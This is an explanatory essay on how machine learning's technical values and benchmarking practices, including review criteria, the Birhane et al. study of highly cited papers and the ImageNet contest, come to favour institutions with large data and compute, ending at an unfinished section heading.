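# How the technical goals of machine learning research come to reflect private-sector priorities

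## How machine learning research decides what counts as progress

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The learned program is called a model. Chatbots, dictation software and image generators are models or contain them. Researchers publish mainly through a few large annual conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

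Machine learning, like any field, has values, meaning properties that its members treat as desirable in a piece of work. Four come up constantly: performance, generalization, efficiency and novelty. Philosophers of science call a value epistemic when it helps in reaching the truth, as accuracy, scope and simplicity are supposed to do. Whether the four are neutral is disputed, though they look like epistemic values or at least good engineering. To show why, the example below follows an imaginary paper from idea to product, using real conferences and their actual rules.

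Suppose, then, that two doctoral students have a new trick for training speech recognition models, which turn recordings into text.

### Picking a problem that comes with a score

The students could try their trick on a language with few speakers or on English. A local clinic would like written records of consultations in the first language, but nobody has assembled recordings to test a model on. English has a public collection of recordings with correct transcripts, plus a list of what every earlier method scored. The students pick English because they can show in a few months, with one number, that the trick works.

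A benchmark is a shared dataset or task with a score that researchers use to compare models. The best score so far is called the state of the art. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), a benchmark ideally stands in for a real-world task, so that a better score means a real advance.

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to government funders rather than companies. They introduced it after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a slump in funding and confidence, because they wanted to know what their grants were buying. One advantage is that a rich institution pays once to collect and label the data, and others can then compete on it. Another is that, because everyone accepts the same measure, the field can tell quickly whether a method is better, without waiting for theory or peer review.

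The drawback is that a benchmark score comes to stand for the problem itself. When researchers settle on a benchmark, they in effect endorse it as a fair picture of the task, and Koch and colleagues add that companies looking for methods to adopt take a high score as a sign of how a model will do in the real world. Most researchers have little say in what the benchmarks contain, because, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes, they typically use ones they did not curate. Where one benchmark dominates, methods that happen to suit its quirks have an advantage. Use is also concentrated in a small share of datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that in Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and their scores, the top 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as all the other language datasets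 combined. In computer vision, the top 5% matched the rest.

The students chose work on which they could show progress, so they left out the clinic's language from the start. They did this before any reviewer had read their work, and no company had asked them to.

### What the paper claims

A few months later they have results, and the abstract of their paper makes four claims.

| Value | Meaning | The students' claim |
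|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well a model scores on a chosen measure and dataset | It gets 4 words in 100 wrong on the benchmark; the best earlier method got 5 wrong |
| Generalization | Good performance on data, tasks or settings other than those of training | It learned from audiobooks and still copes with phone calls |
| Efficiency | Getting a result with less of some resource, such as data, computing power, energy or time | It matches the older method's error rate with half the compute |
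| Novelty | The claim that a method or result is new | Nobody has trained a speech model this way before |

Compute is the field's word for the computing power that goes into training or running a model.

Each claim depends on a choice that the number does not show. An error rate counts a misheard drug name the same as a misheard "um". A model that works on phone calls may not work in a noisy consulting room. Halving the compute might let a small lab afford the model, or it might let a large company train one twice the size for the same money. The students made these choices in good faith, mostly by following the last paper on the subject.

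### What reviewers reward

Researchers submit their papers to NeurIPS, where other researchers from universities and companies review them. Submissions to the main program grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). In 2025, 21,921 technical reviewers and 641 ethics reviewers helped NeurIPS select 5,290 papers, about a quarter of those submitted (NeurIPS, 2025).

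NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. Performance falls under significance, where reviewers consider whether the paper handles a difficult task "in a better way than previous work" and whether researchers or practitioners are likely to build on it. Novelty falls under originality, which does not require a wholly new method. The guidelines treat a fresh insight into existing methods, or an improvement in efficiency or fairness, as equally valuable.

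The ICML (2026) review form is similar. Reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. A 6 requires "exceptional impact on one or more areas of AI", and a 5 requires a strong effect on a single sub-area or a somewhat weaker one across several areas. The form covers effects on society in a question about whether the authors have adequately discussed limitations and possible negative effects, and in a box for flagging ethical problems. A paper can be rejected for ethical concerns that its authors leave unaddressed. Public benefit can count in a paper's favor because the significance question mentions practical utility, but it has no rating of its own.

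Still, neither set of rules requires reviewers to demand a record score. At NeurIPS, a theory paper doesn't have to outperform earlier work or even include an experiment. There is also a category for "use-inspired" papers, which must start from the existing needs of people outside the NeurIPS community, and reviewers of these papers should expect unusual datasets. The clinic project would have fitted this category well. NeurIPS (2026) runs a separate track for papers on evaluations and datasets, and its instructions to reviewers of competition proposals (NeurIPS, 2026) call for scientific insight and "not just a leaderboard". The organizers plainly know that researchers are drawn to chasing high scores. Reviewers may still demand such scores, however. Koch and colleagues cite the complaint that papers need state-of-the-art results on established benchmarks to get published at all, and that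 this holds back new ideas.

*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) examined reviews of 182 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and found that reviewers tend to check claims of novelty against earlier work themselves. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) collected remarks from ICLR 2026, including one reviewer's praise for a paper that defined a completely new research problem. Another reviewer marked down an object-detection system as "primarily procedural integration of existing components". That criticism would worry anyone who wanted to build something useful for a clinic from parts that already work, although the NeurIPS rules count a well-argued combination of existing techniques as original.

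Peer review is a loose filter. NeurIPS has twice sent a set of papers to two separate committees to see whether they would agree. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021. Acceptance varies with topic as well as luck. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) reports that, among 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026, the chances of acceptance at the same score differed across topics. They differed by a factor of eight in the most extreme comparison, but by far less in typical ones. The study is observational and covers one conference, so it doesn't establish why the chances differed. But it suggests that a field's priorities affect acceptance through the people who turn scores into decisions, as well as through the written criteria.

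A good idea can also succeed after a conference rejects it. *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track devoted to refutations, lists some embarrassing cases. NeurIPS rejected knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a large one, in 2014. ICLR at first rejected Adam, which became a standard procedure for adjusting a model during training, and then reversed the decision. Both methods became enormously influential.

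### From acceptance to products

Suppose the students are lucky and their paper is accepted. Its influence then depends on whether other people use it. Some cite it in passing, while others try to beat its score or download the code and build the trick into their own models. A very few ideas become the basis for large numbers of papers. NeurIPS (2026) gives as examples the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, and "LLM judges", which are language models that grade other models' output. Eventually an engineer at a phone company notices the speech trick and adds it to the dictation feature, which then works slightly better for millions of English speakers.

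The students may well go on to work for the company that uses their technique. In its call for exhibitors, NeurIPS (2024) described the conference as "an extraordinary recruiting opportunity". The next year's top-level exhibitors included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and ByteDance, along with trading firms such as Citadel and Jane Street and a few non-profits (NeurIPS, 2025). A student who hopes for a job at one of these organizations has a reason to work on what it wants, even without being told to.

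Employers are one of several groups that influence what counts as progress. Authors choose the problem and the benchmark, and reviewers and conference organizers decide which work is presented. Funders can change how everyone's work is judged, as the agencies that introduced benchmarking did. Owners of data have a less visible influence, since a firm with a million hours of recorded calls can train and test on material that students will never hear. Owners of compute can run experiments that others can only read about, and the hardware comes from very few suppliers. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the yearly statistical report of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

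Companies also influence what counts as progress outside conferences. When a large developer releases a flagship model, it publishes a launch post or a system card (a document on the model's abilities and risks) with a table of scores on benchmarks it has chosen. Researchers now treat those choices as a guide to what matters. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) used the benchmarks in 267 such documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta as one of three indicators of what the field pays attention to, alongside industry indices and recognition by the research community. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) takes any benchmark that at least two of five recent release reports cite as "load-bearing evidence of capability". What companies leave out can then get less attention. In the recent commercial releases that *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*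 (2026) tabulates, developers who tested for social bias relied on accuracy on the BBQ question set, either alone or with one other measure.

### Who builds the models

The most-quoted figures on how far model building has moved into companies come from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which takes them from a database kept by the research organization Epoch AI. The index counts 95 notable models for 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, collaborations between industry and academia 5, academia alone 1, and other organizations 2. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) together account for more than two fifths of the total.

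Developers released most of these models in ways that limit what outsiders can do with them. They offered 45 of the 95 through an API, which lets others send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. The next most common form was open weights without restrictions, where the developer publishes the model's trained parameters so that others can run and adapt it. Only 4 of the 95 came with open-source training code, and 80 came with no training code, whereas in 2020 the two groups were about equal. The students could put questions to most of today's leading models, but they could not retrain one to test whether their trick improves it.

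"Notable" needs some care, however. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognized benchmark
- historical significance
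- equal importance in the judgment of Epoch's staff

A model can therefore qualify for the list because it is expensive. Some of industry's lead follows from this definition, since companies are the ones that can afford such models, and a cheap, competent model for one clinic's patients would probably meet none of the conditions. The list is also incomplete. Stanford HAI describes it as manually curated, and Epoch AI finds new entries partly by watching the news and key labs' releases, with thinner coverage of specialized areas such as audio generation. The totals also change. The sector figures come from a February 12, 2026 snapshot that lists 50 models for the United States and 30 for China, while Stanford HAI's web summary gives 59 and 35 for the same year, perhaps because Epoch keeps adding entries.

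The main finding still holds, because a few missing university models could not close a lead of 87 to 1. But that figure counts who builds large, popular or record-setting models, not who does machine learning research. Measuring the latter would require counting papers and their corporate ties, meaning links to a company through an author's affiliation or through funding.

Defenders of the field's goals hold that accurate, general and cheap models are good for everyone, whoever builds them. Critics, including Abeba Birhane and colleagues in a study of highly cited papers, reply that the goals, as the field defines them, favour the largest technology companies and elite universities over the public. Another possibility is that they favour whoever holds the data and the compute, in which case a government or university with enough of both would benefit as much as a company.

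## What the most cited papers say they value

The critics rely heavily on one study, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, which Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri, Dallas Card, William Agnew, Ravit Dotan and Michelle Bao presented in 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The six researchers read 100 of the most cited machine learning papers sentence by sentence and recorded what each paper presents as good. They were challenging the idea that machine learning is neutral and that its effects on society are other people's responsibility. They admit that people rarely defend this idea in print, but think that much of the field takes it for granted.

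"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" finds the same few technical values in most of the highly cited papers it examines, and very little about society. It also makes a bolder claim, that the field defines its main values in ways that centralize power, meaning that the usual definitions mostly benefit people who are already powerful and neglect the least advantaged. A close reading can establish what the papers praise, but who benefits depends partly on the world outside them, so on that question it can only make an answer more or less plausible.

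The study exists in three versions, and some of their figures differ a good deal. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) posted a preprint under the same title in June 2021. Birhane (2021) reported results from the same project that October in a doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*. The figures below are from the 2022 conference version, except where the thesis is named.

### From a sentence to a label

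The team selected the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, leaving a ten-year gap so that a passing fashion would not dominate the results. They chose highly cited papers because these both reflect and shape what the field values, and conference papers because page limits force writers to decide what to emphasize.

They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all. They noted which values each sentence upholds, how far each paper connects its project to a societal need, whether it discusses possible harm, and who employed and funded its authors.

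The team had no existing list of machine learning's values, so they built one as they read. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature so that they wouldn't miss these if they came up. Then they read ten randomly chosen papers together, adding a value whenever a sentence presented something not yet on the list as good, and discussed each case until everyone agreed. While annotating the full set, any member could propose another value, and the group decided whether to add it. The list grew to 75 values. The team later merged closely related values, so that accuracy and state-of-the-art results count as performance, while speed, low cost and sparing use of data, labels, energy or memory count as efficiency. In the end they report 59 values that the papers uphold.

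One sentence from the sample illustrates the procedure. Prateek Jain, Raghu Meka and Inderjit Dhillon write that "we propose a simple and fast algorithm SVP (Singular Value Projection) for rank minimization". Rank minimization means finding the simplest table of numbers that fits the available information. It can be used to predict how viewers would rate films they have not seen. The researchers end the sentence with a condition under which their method finds the right answer.

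An annotator asks what the sentence presents as good. "Simple" and "fast" are obvious answers, and Birhane and colleagues treat phrases such as "we propose" as implicit claims of novelty. Their appendices therefore list the sentence under Fast, Novelty and Simplicity, and Fast is counted as part of efficiency. The percentages are shares of papers, so this paper counts once toward efficiency however often it mentions speed. The paper gets the lowest marks on the scales for societal need and possible harm because it mentions neither.

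The example also shows how much judgment goes into a label. The sentence gives a condition under which a method is sure to work, which is a theoretical guarantee, but the team did not apply its label of that name. Another annotator could reasonably have added it. More strangely, two of the 100 random sentences in the appendices are labeled Beneficence, an ethical principle about doing good to people, though both describe technical benefits, in one case those of a way of solving equations. Labeling them this way works against the team's own thesis, since it counts an ethical value where there is none.

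### Six values and a near silence

The results for the main values and for the two scales are as follows, with the thesis's figures for comparison.

| Share of the 100 papers | Conference version, 2022 | Thesis, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold performance | 96% | 87% |
| Uphold generalization | 89% | 79% |
| Uphold building on past work | 88% | 79% |
| Uphold quantitative evidence | 85% | 72% |
| Uphold efficiency | 84% | 73% |
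| Uphold novelty | 77% | 63% |
| Mention no societal need | 68% | 71% |
| Rigorously justify a link to a societal need | 4% | 3% |
| Mention no possible harm | 98% | 98% |

The same six values rank highest in both versions, but their percentages differ by 9 to 14 points, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. The scores for societal need also show a smaller discrepancy, which doesn't affect the argument. Birhane and colleagues print a score beside each of the 100 papers in their appendices, and those scores add up to the thesis's figures, with three papers at the top mark instead of four.

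Most of the papers (68%) mention no societal need. Another 17% name one without explaining how the work would meet it, 11% explain the link to some extent, and 4% justify it rigorously. To get the top mark, a paper had to justify the link in as much detail as researchers normally give to technical claims, whether or not the annotators found the case convincing. Papers that did so include a method for training one language model across several languages and a study of machine-written fake news, both from 2019. More often, papers mention a practical use in the introduction, such as recognizing objects in pictures, and hardly return to it.

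The fake news study is also the only paper that discusses possible harm, though one other, which introduces a benchmark for language models, mentions it. The papers that don't mention harm include work on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesizing video, although critics had already written a good deal about facial surveillance and deepfakes. No paper in the sample mentions autonomy, justice or respect for persons. This finding is credible because the team had ethical principles on their list from the beginning.

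A paper isn't necessarily at fault for not discussing how its results might be used. Someone who proves that a training procedure settles on a good solution may have no particular use in mind, and the sample contains plenty of work of that kind. But a researcher who publishes a face-swapping method has little excuse for not discussing its uses, because they are easy to foresee.

### How a technical value could centralize power

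Although none of the main values sounds political, Birhane and colleagues argue that they become so when researchers decide what counts as performing well, generalizing or being efficient.

These papers consistently measure performance as the share of test cases a model gets right, counting every case equally. Suppose a speech test has 900 recordings of people with a majority accent and 100 of people with a minority accent. Model A gets 95% of the majority recordings and 60% of the minority ones right, or 915 out of 1,000. Model B gets 93% and 75%, or 912. Model A scores higher, although B is much better for minority speakers and only slightly worse for everyone else. If the two groups counted equally, B would score 84% and A 77.5%. Researchers who work on fairness have proposed many alternatives to the plain average, but the team found no discussion of them in the sample. Using the plain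 average neglects minorities, but it does not obviously help large companies, since a university that used it would neglect the same people.

The team's point about data concerns companies more directly. Researchers tend to test on large existing datasets, often because earlier papers did. This assumes such data are available and favors institutions that can afford to collect and process them. Birhane gives the example of a spam-filtering paper whose "real-world application" is hundreds of thousands of people labeling their email in a system such as Yahoo Mail or Gmail. Few people outside a large email provider could run that test. But poorer institutions can compete using datasets that richer ones have released, so large datasets favor the rich most clearly when their owners keep them private.

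Birhane and colleagues also point out that when the papers evaluate performance, they do not consider whether the people pictured in a dataset agreed to be there, and they assume that each example has one true label, though somebody had to choose it. They add that the papers use "success", "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for accuracy. Under that usage, a system that is safer, or that the people affected helped to design, would not obviously count as any of these.

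In these papers, generalization mostly means performance on several datasets or tasks instead of one. The choice of tasks often looks arbitrary. Birhane quotes a video paper's promise of "many applications from face swapping to human motion transfer" and asks why these should be the tasks that matter. The ideal of one model for every setting raises a deeper objection. Pursuing it gives researchers a reason to gather data from many areas of life and represent them all in the same way. Whoever builds the model then decides how it represents everyone else, and people with unusual needs have to fit in. Assuming that new cases will resemble old ones is also risky, because predictions are then based on past injustice. For example, if a lender refuses credit to a district because a model predicts poverty there, the refusal may help cause that poverty.

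A general model can also be the only one a small community gets. If a clinic has patients who speak a little-used language and no recordings to train on, a model that carries over from other languages might serve it tolerably well. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that people associate generalization with wider access, but conclude that in practice researchers often pursue "one model to rule them all". At least one paper in their sample is an exception, since its multilingual training method earned their top mark for its link to a societal need. The case against generalization therefore depends on which settings a model carries over to and who can adapt it afterwards.

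Birhane and colleagues' argument about power is most specific when it turns to efficiency. They find that the papers usually mention efficiency as a way to scale up, not to save resources. One paper, for example, describes a learning system that uses a single machine better and also "scales to thousands of machines". While 84% of the papers value efficiency, only 15% of those, about a dozen papers, value needing few resources. Many include evidence that efficiency makes larger models or datasets possible, but none has evidence that it helps people with little equipment or reduces the demand for hardware, data or energy. The team compares this to Jevons's paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. Everyone else falls further behind if the richest institutions use every gain in efficiency to build a larger model.

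The 15% is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Birhane and colleagues label "Requires few resources" separately from other kinds of efficiency, such as low cost, energy efficiency, data efficiency and memory efficiency. A paper on fitting a model into less memory could land among the other 85%, even if the result ran on a cheap laptop. The label also covers a sentence, printed in their appendices, warning that using fewer resources "tends to produce less compelling results", and another sentence that is also labeled "Large scale". The figure therefore cannot cleanly separate research that aims for scale from research that aims to use fewer resources. The complete lack of evidence about poorly equipped users is a better argument, although whether efficiency spreads AI or concentrates it depends on what people do with the savings, which these papers could not have shown.

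Novelty and building on past work usually appear together in a paper's introduction, where writers describe earlier work and then their own contribution. That contribution is mostly a new method or a theoretical result. Very few claim credit for applying an existing method in a new area, or for a philosophical argument or a synthesis, which leaves little room for a clinic's system built from familiar parts. Researchers also keep using the same datasets for years or decades, even when these poorly match real use. Birhane adds that some keep using datasets that their creators have withdrawn for ethical reasons. On this view, the field becomes conservative, and researchers keep improving their scores but seldom ask whether the scores measure the right thing.

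Birhane and colleagues write that novelty "is denied to work that critiques or rectifies socially harmful aspects" of datasets, but their sample can't show this. They read only heavily cited papers that conferences had accepted, so they could not see what reviewers rejected. The sample is also more critical than their description suggests. It includes *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which challenges results on a famous image benchmark, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which breaks published defenses against attacks on models. Researchers can evidently win citations by showing that their colleagues' results are fragile, but the sample lacks criticism about harm to people outside the field.

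### Who wrote the papers and who paid

The study's figures on companies are its most quoted and the easiest to confuse, because some are based only on authors' employers while others also include funding.

| Share of the most cited papers | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author affiliated with a company | 24% | 55% |
| At least one author affiliated with big tech | 13% | 47% |
| A tie to any company, through affiliation or funding | 45% | 79% |
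| A tie to big tech, through affiliation or funding | 21% | 66% |

The earlier versions differ most from the conference version in their figures for corporate affiliation. Birhane reported in an earlier version that the share of papers with company-affiliated authors rose from 24% to 71%, and the share with big tech authors from 11% to 58%. The conference version replaced the 71% figure with 55%.

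The study counts fifteen organizations as big tech. Birhane and colleagues took fourteen from earlier research and added DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. The fourteen include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Facebook, but also Uber, OpenAI and Element AI, a Canadian start-up that was not a tech giant. The list is therefore slightly broad, but the growth is far too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

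A paper also counts as having a company tie if just one of its ten authors works for a company. In 2018/19, 81% of the influential papers still had ties to universities and 79% had ties to companies, so at least 60% had ties to both. Of the papers with university affiliations, 80% involved a university in the top 50 of the QS ranking for computer science.

Company-affiliated authors were more common on the most cited papers than in the field at large. Birhane and colleagues cite an automated count by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, in which such authors appeared on 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019, up from 10% at each in 2005. Company researchers may have had better resources, or other researchers may have paid more attention to work from famous laboratories.

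These findings do not establish whether companies caused the field to hold these values. The team says only that the growth in company ties is "consistent with" values that centralize power. Their percentages for the values combine all four years, so they do not show whether the values in papers changed as company ties grew.

### Objections to the method

A sample of the hundred most cited papers probably overstates how much researchers value generality, because a general method that many people can reuse will collect far more citations than a speech system for one clinic. Birhane and colleagues reply that they chose such papers on purpose. Qualitative researchers call this purposive sampling, which means picking information-rich cases to understand them in depth, not to estimate an average. The team leaves it to others to find out whether the results hold for more years and conferences.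 This is a reasonable defense of the sample, but it limits the conclusion to influential papers, and the team ends by drawing a conclusion about the entire discipline.

Larger but cruder counts suggest that the ranking of values, at least, extends beyond the most cited papers. Birhane and colleagues trained simple programs on their own labels and ran them on all NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008 to 2020. The values appeared in broadly similar proportions, but most of the programs labeled so poorly that the team warns against relying on them. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) processed 226,600 abstracts and also found that AI subfields such as computer vision stress performance, generalizability and novelty.

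Another objection is that people's reasons for doing research may not appear in their papers. A student may care a great deal about patients but write about error rates because reviewers understand error rates. The team largely accepts this. They point out that researchers write these papers to win the approval of reviewers from their own community, so they treat the text as a guide to what researchers believe that community values. On this reading, the study measures the standards a newcomer has to meet, which may matter more than private motives to how a field's goals take shape. However, a paper's silence about society doesn't prove that its authors were indifferent to it. NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement on broader impacts only in 2020, after the last papers in the sample.

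In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, a review of the preprint for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gupta (2021) suggests that researchers in 2008 and 2009 may have said nothing about harm because the discussion of AI's effects on society is more recent. As a rough check, the list of individual scores shows that both papers that mention harm date from 2019, which fits the suggestion. But the sample has 53 papers from 2018 and 2019, and the other 51 don't mention harm either.

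Then there is the question of whether different people would label the papers in the same way. Pairs of annotators independently covered 40% of the papers, and in assigning values they agreed 87.0% of the time. That sounds better than it is. Most of the 75 values are absent from any given paper, so two people will often agree merely by leaving the same boxes empty. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

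kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For example, if two annotators each picked 10 of the 75 values at random for a paper, they would still agree on about 77% of the values. If they actually agreed on 87%, kappa would be (0.87 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or a little over 0.4. Birhane and colleagues report a kappa of 0.45 for values per paper, using a variant that allows for many labels, and describe it as moderate.

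Annotators agreed more closely on some of the most important results. Weighted kappa was 0.60 for how well a paper justifies a link to society and 0.79 for its discussion of harm. Their rankings of the values by how common they are agreed at 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. The findings that performance dominates and that papers almost never discuss harm are therefore solid, but the one-point gap between quantitative evidence and efficiency is not meaningful.

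These statistics cover only the labels. The annotators' shared outlook matters more for the judgment that a value, as the field defines it, centralizes power. In a statement about themselves, Birhane and colleagues say their backgrounds include critical theory and community organizing, and they call "the cloak of objectivity" part of what they are challenging. Birhane titled the thesis chapter on the study "AI: from Simulating Intelligence to Consolidating Financial Empire". People with these views may well see a grab for scale in what an engineer would consider a faster algorithm. The team concedes that other researchers might have found a somewhat different set of values, but expects they would agree on the most common ones.

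The team guarded against bias mostly through its procedures. They had to tie every value to a sentence, they revisited papers they had annotated early on, and they drew the quotations for each value at random instead of picking the most incriminating. They also looked for cases that went against the pattern, such as papers with unusually strong links to societal needs. Most usefully, they published the annotation scheme and all the annotations, so a skeptic can relabel the same sentences. Gupta, who admires the study, would like to see how well a broader group of annotators would agree, especially if they came from other fields. If that group included people who think well of industry research, it could also test the interpretations about power, which are the most open to disagreement.

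The sample ends in 2019, the latest year available when the team began. The rise of chatbots has since brought far more public argument about what AI does to society. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) covers about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. The researchers used a program to classify whether each paper's main question was a societal one, such as fairness, safety or health care. About 12% of the papers qualified, and attention to society rose and fell over the period without a clear trend. This suggests that the field did not change direction after 2019. The 12% is not comparable with the 32% of highly cited papers that at least mention a societal need, because the 2025 study used a stricter test and drew its papers from an online repository, including a category devoted to computers and society. Whether the field's most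 influential work changed is harder to say. Repeating the original study on recent conference papers would give only part of the answer, because companies now present many of their leading models in launch posts and system cards instead.

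## How methods of evaluation favour those with the most data and compute

Birhane and colleagues argue that the field defines performance in a way that helps the already powerful, but counting what papers praise cannot show how this happens. One of them, Ravit Dotan, had proposed a mechanism two years earlier with the computer scientist Smitha Milli. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020), they argue that when one type of model becomes popular, researchers also change the tests they use to judge all types. If the popular type needs a great deal of data and compute, the new tests favour whoever has them.

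### How a popular model changes the tests

Machine learning models come in several types. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests. A support vector machine separates groups of examples by drawing a boundary between them. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.

Dotan and Milli observe that researchers tend to commit to one type of model. Those who identify with deep learning, for example, take its successes on some problems as a sign that it will succeed on others. The 2019 ICML had at least seven workshops on deep learning.

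Researchers' commitment to deep learning affects which problems they choose. Deep learning did well at recognizing images but less well at reasoning about cause and effect, which other types of machine learning often handled better. Many researchers tried to improve neural networks' causal reasoning rather than switch to another type. When a network failed, they could adjust its settings or blame a shortage of data.

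Researchers and companies also build tools for the type of model they favor. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, so chipmakers designed hardware for that. Facebook and Google released free software (PyTorch and TensorFlow) that made neural networks much easier to build. A newcomer then has a practical reason to choose neural networks, whatever their merits.

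Finally, the tests used to judge models change. To choose between types of model, researchers need to agree on which problems matter and how much data a model may reasonably use, but people committed to different types disagree about both. Dotan and Milli compare this to Thomas Kuhn's account of paradigms, the shared frameworks within which scientists normally work. Kuhn held that rival paradigms have different standards of success, so no neutral test can decide between them. The comparison doesn't depend on his more contested claims, such as that scientists in different paradigms mean different things by the same words. Dotan and Milli also draw on Imre Lakatos, who observed that scientists protect the core of a research program by revising the assumptions around it, much as an engineer asks for more data instead of giving up the neural network.

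### When the size of the dataset picks the winner

Dotan and Milli illustrate the problem with a sketch of two curves. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that two speech models improve with the number of training recordings, n, as follows:

accuracy of model A = 74 + 2 × log₁₀(n)

accuracy of model B = 35 + 10 × log₁₀(n)

Suppose every tenfold increase in recordings adds 2 percentage points to A's accuracy and 10 to B's, and each recording costs a dollar to collect and transcribe.

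| Training recordings | Cost of the data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 | 80% | 65% |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | 82% | 75% |
| 100,000 | $100,000 | 84% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 86% | 95% |

The accuracy curves for models A and B cross at about 75,000 recordings. A researcher who compares the models on 1,000 recordings will report that A is more accurate by 15 points, and one who uses a million will report that B is more accurate by 9. Both are right, and they agree that accuracy is what matters, but that agreement doesn't determine how many recordings they should use.

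Choosing to test models on a million recordings can cause unfairness later, even if a rich institution gives the recordings away. Suppose model B beats model A on this test, so researchers spend the next ten years improving B. A phone company with millions of recordings benefits from that work. A clinic with 1,000 recordings in a little-used language would have been better off with A, but hardly anyone is working on A any more.

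In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress has therefore helped builders with large budgets more than those with small budgets.

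But the architectures' curves do not cross, so even a small lab should pick the Transformer, though it gains less from doing so. Most of the other improvements tested helped about equally at every size. The largest model tested had only 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about much bigger models are extrapolations.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Dotan and Milli's main historical case is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labeled pictures. From 2010 to 2017 its organizers ran an annual contest in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. In the first two years nobody entered a deep learning model, and the best error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 the only deep learning entry, AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning.

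Dotan and Milli ask why deep learning's win at ImageNet mattered so much when Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had already used deep learning to win four computer vision contests in the previous year and a half. They think one important difference was ImageNet's size. The better-established PASCAL VOC contest had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,461,406 in 1,000. When ImageNet's creators first described it in 2009, skeptics asked why anyone would want thousands of kinds of object when programs could not yet recognize one kind well.

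After 2012, many researchers came to believe that they could make progress by scaling up. AlexNet's creators wrote that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics chips] and bigger datasets to become available". According to figures from OpenAI that Dotan and Milli reproduce, the compute used to train leading models doubled about every two years before 2012 and roughly every three and a half months afterwards. Deep learning had won a contest with an unusually large dataset, and researchers then made large datasets and heavy computing the normal conditions for judging models.

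Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, give a similar account. Before 2012, data and compute were scarce enough that several types of model were about equally accurate, and each was popular for a time. AlexNet was close in design to a network from 1989, but its creators used graphics chips to train 60 million parameters, compared with the earlier network's 10,000. From 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while the number on other types of model stayed flat, so the other types' share of this fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarking. If researchers equate a paper's importance with a record score, the safest career move is to slightly improve the model that holds the current record.

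Others remember 2012 as a victory for outsiders. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that people began to change their minds only after striking results on a benchmark everyone understood. Defenders of shared benchmarks, including the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also count the episode as a triumph for this reason.

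Both accounts can be true. A public test let an unfashionable group show that its approach worked, and the group's success then changed the resources needed to win. AlexNet's creators needed a free dataset and some graphics cards, whereas François Chollet, whom Koch and Peterson interviewed, spoke of training runs costing $100 million. An outsider with a new idea would find it much harder to repeat AlexNet's success.

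### Ideas that suit the chips

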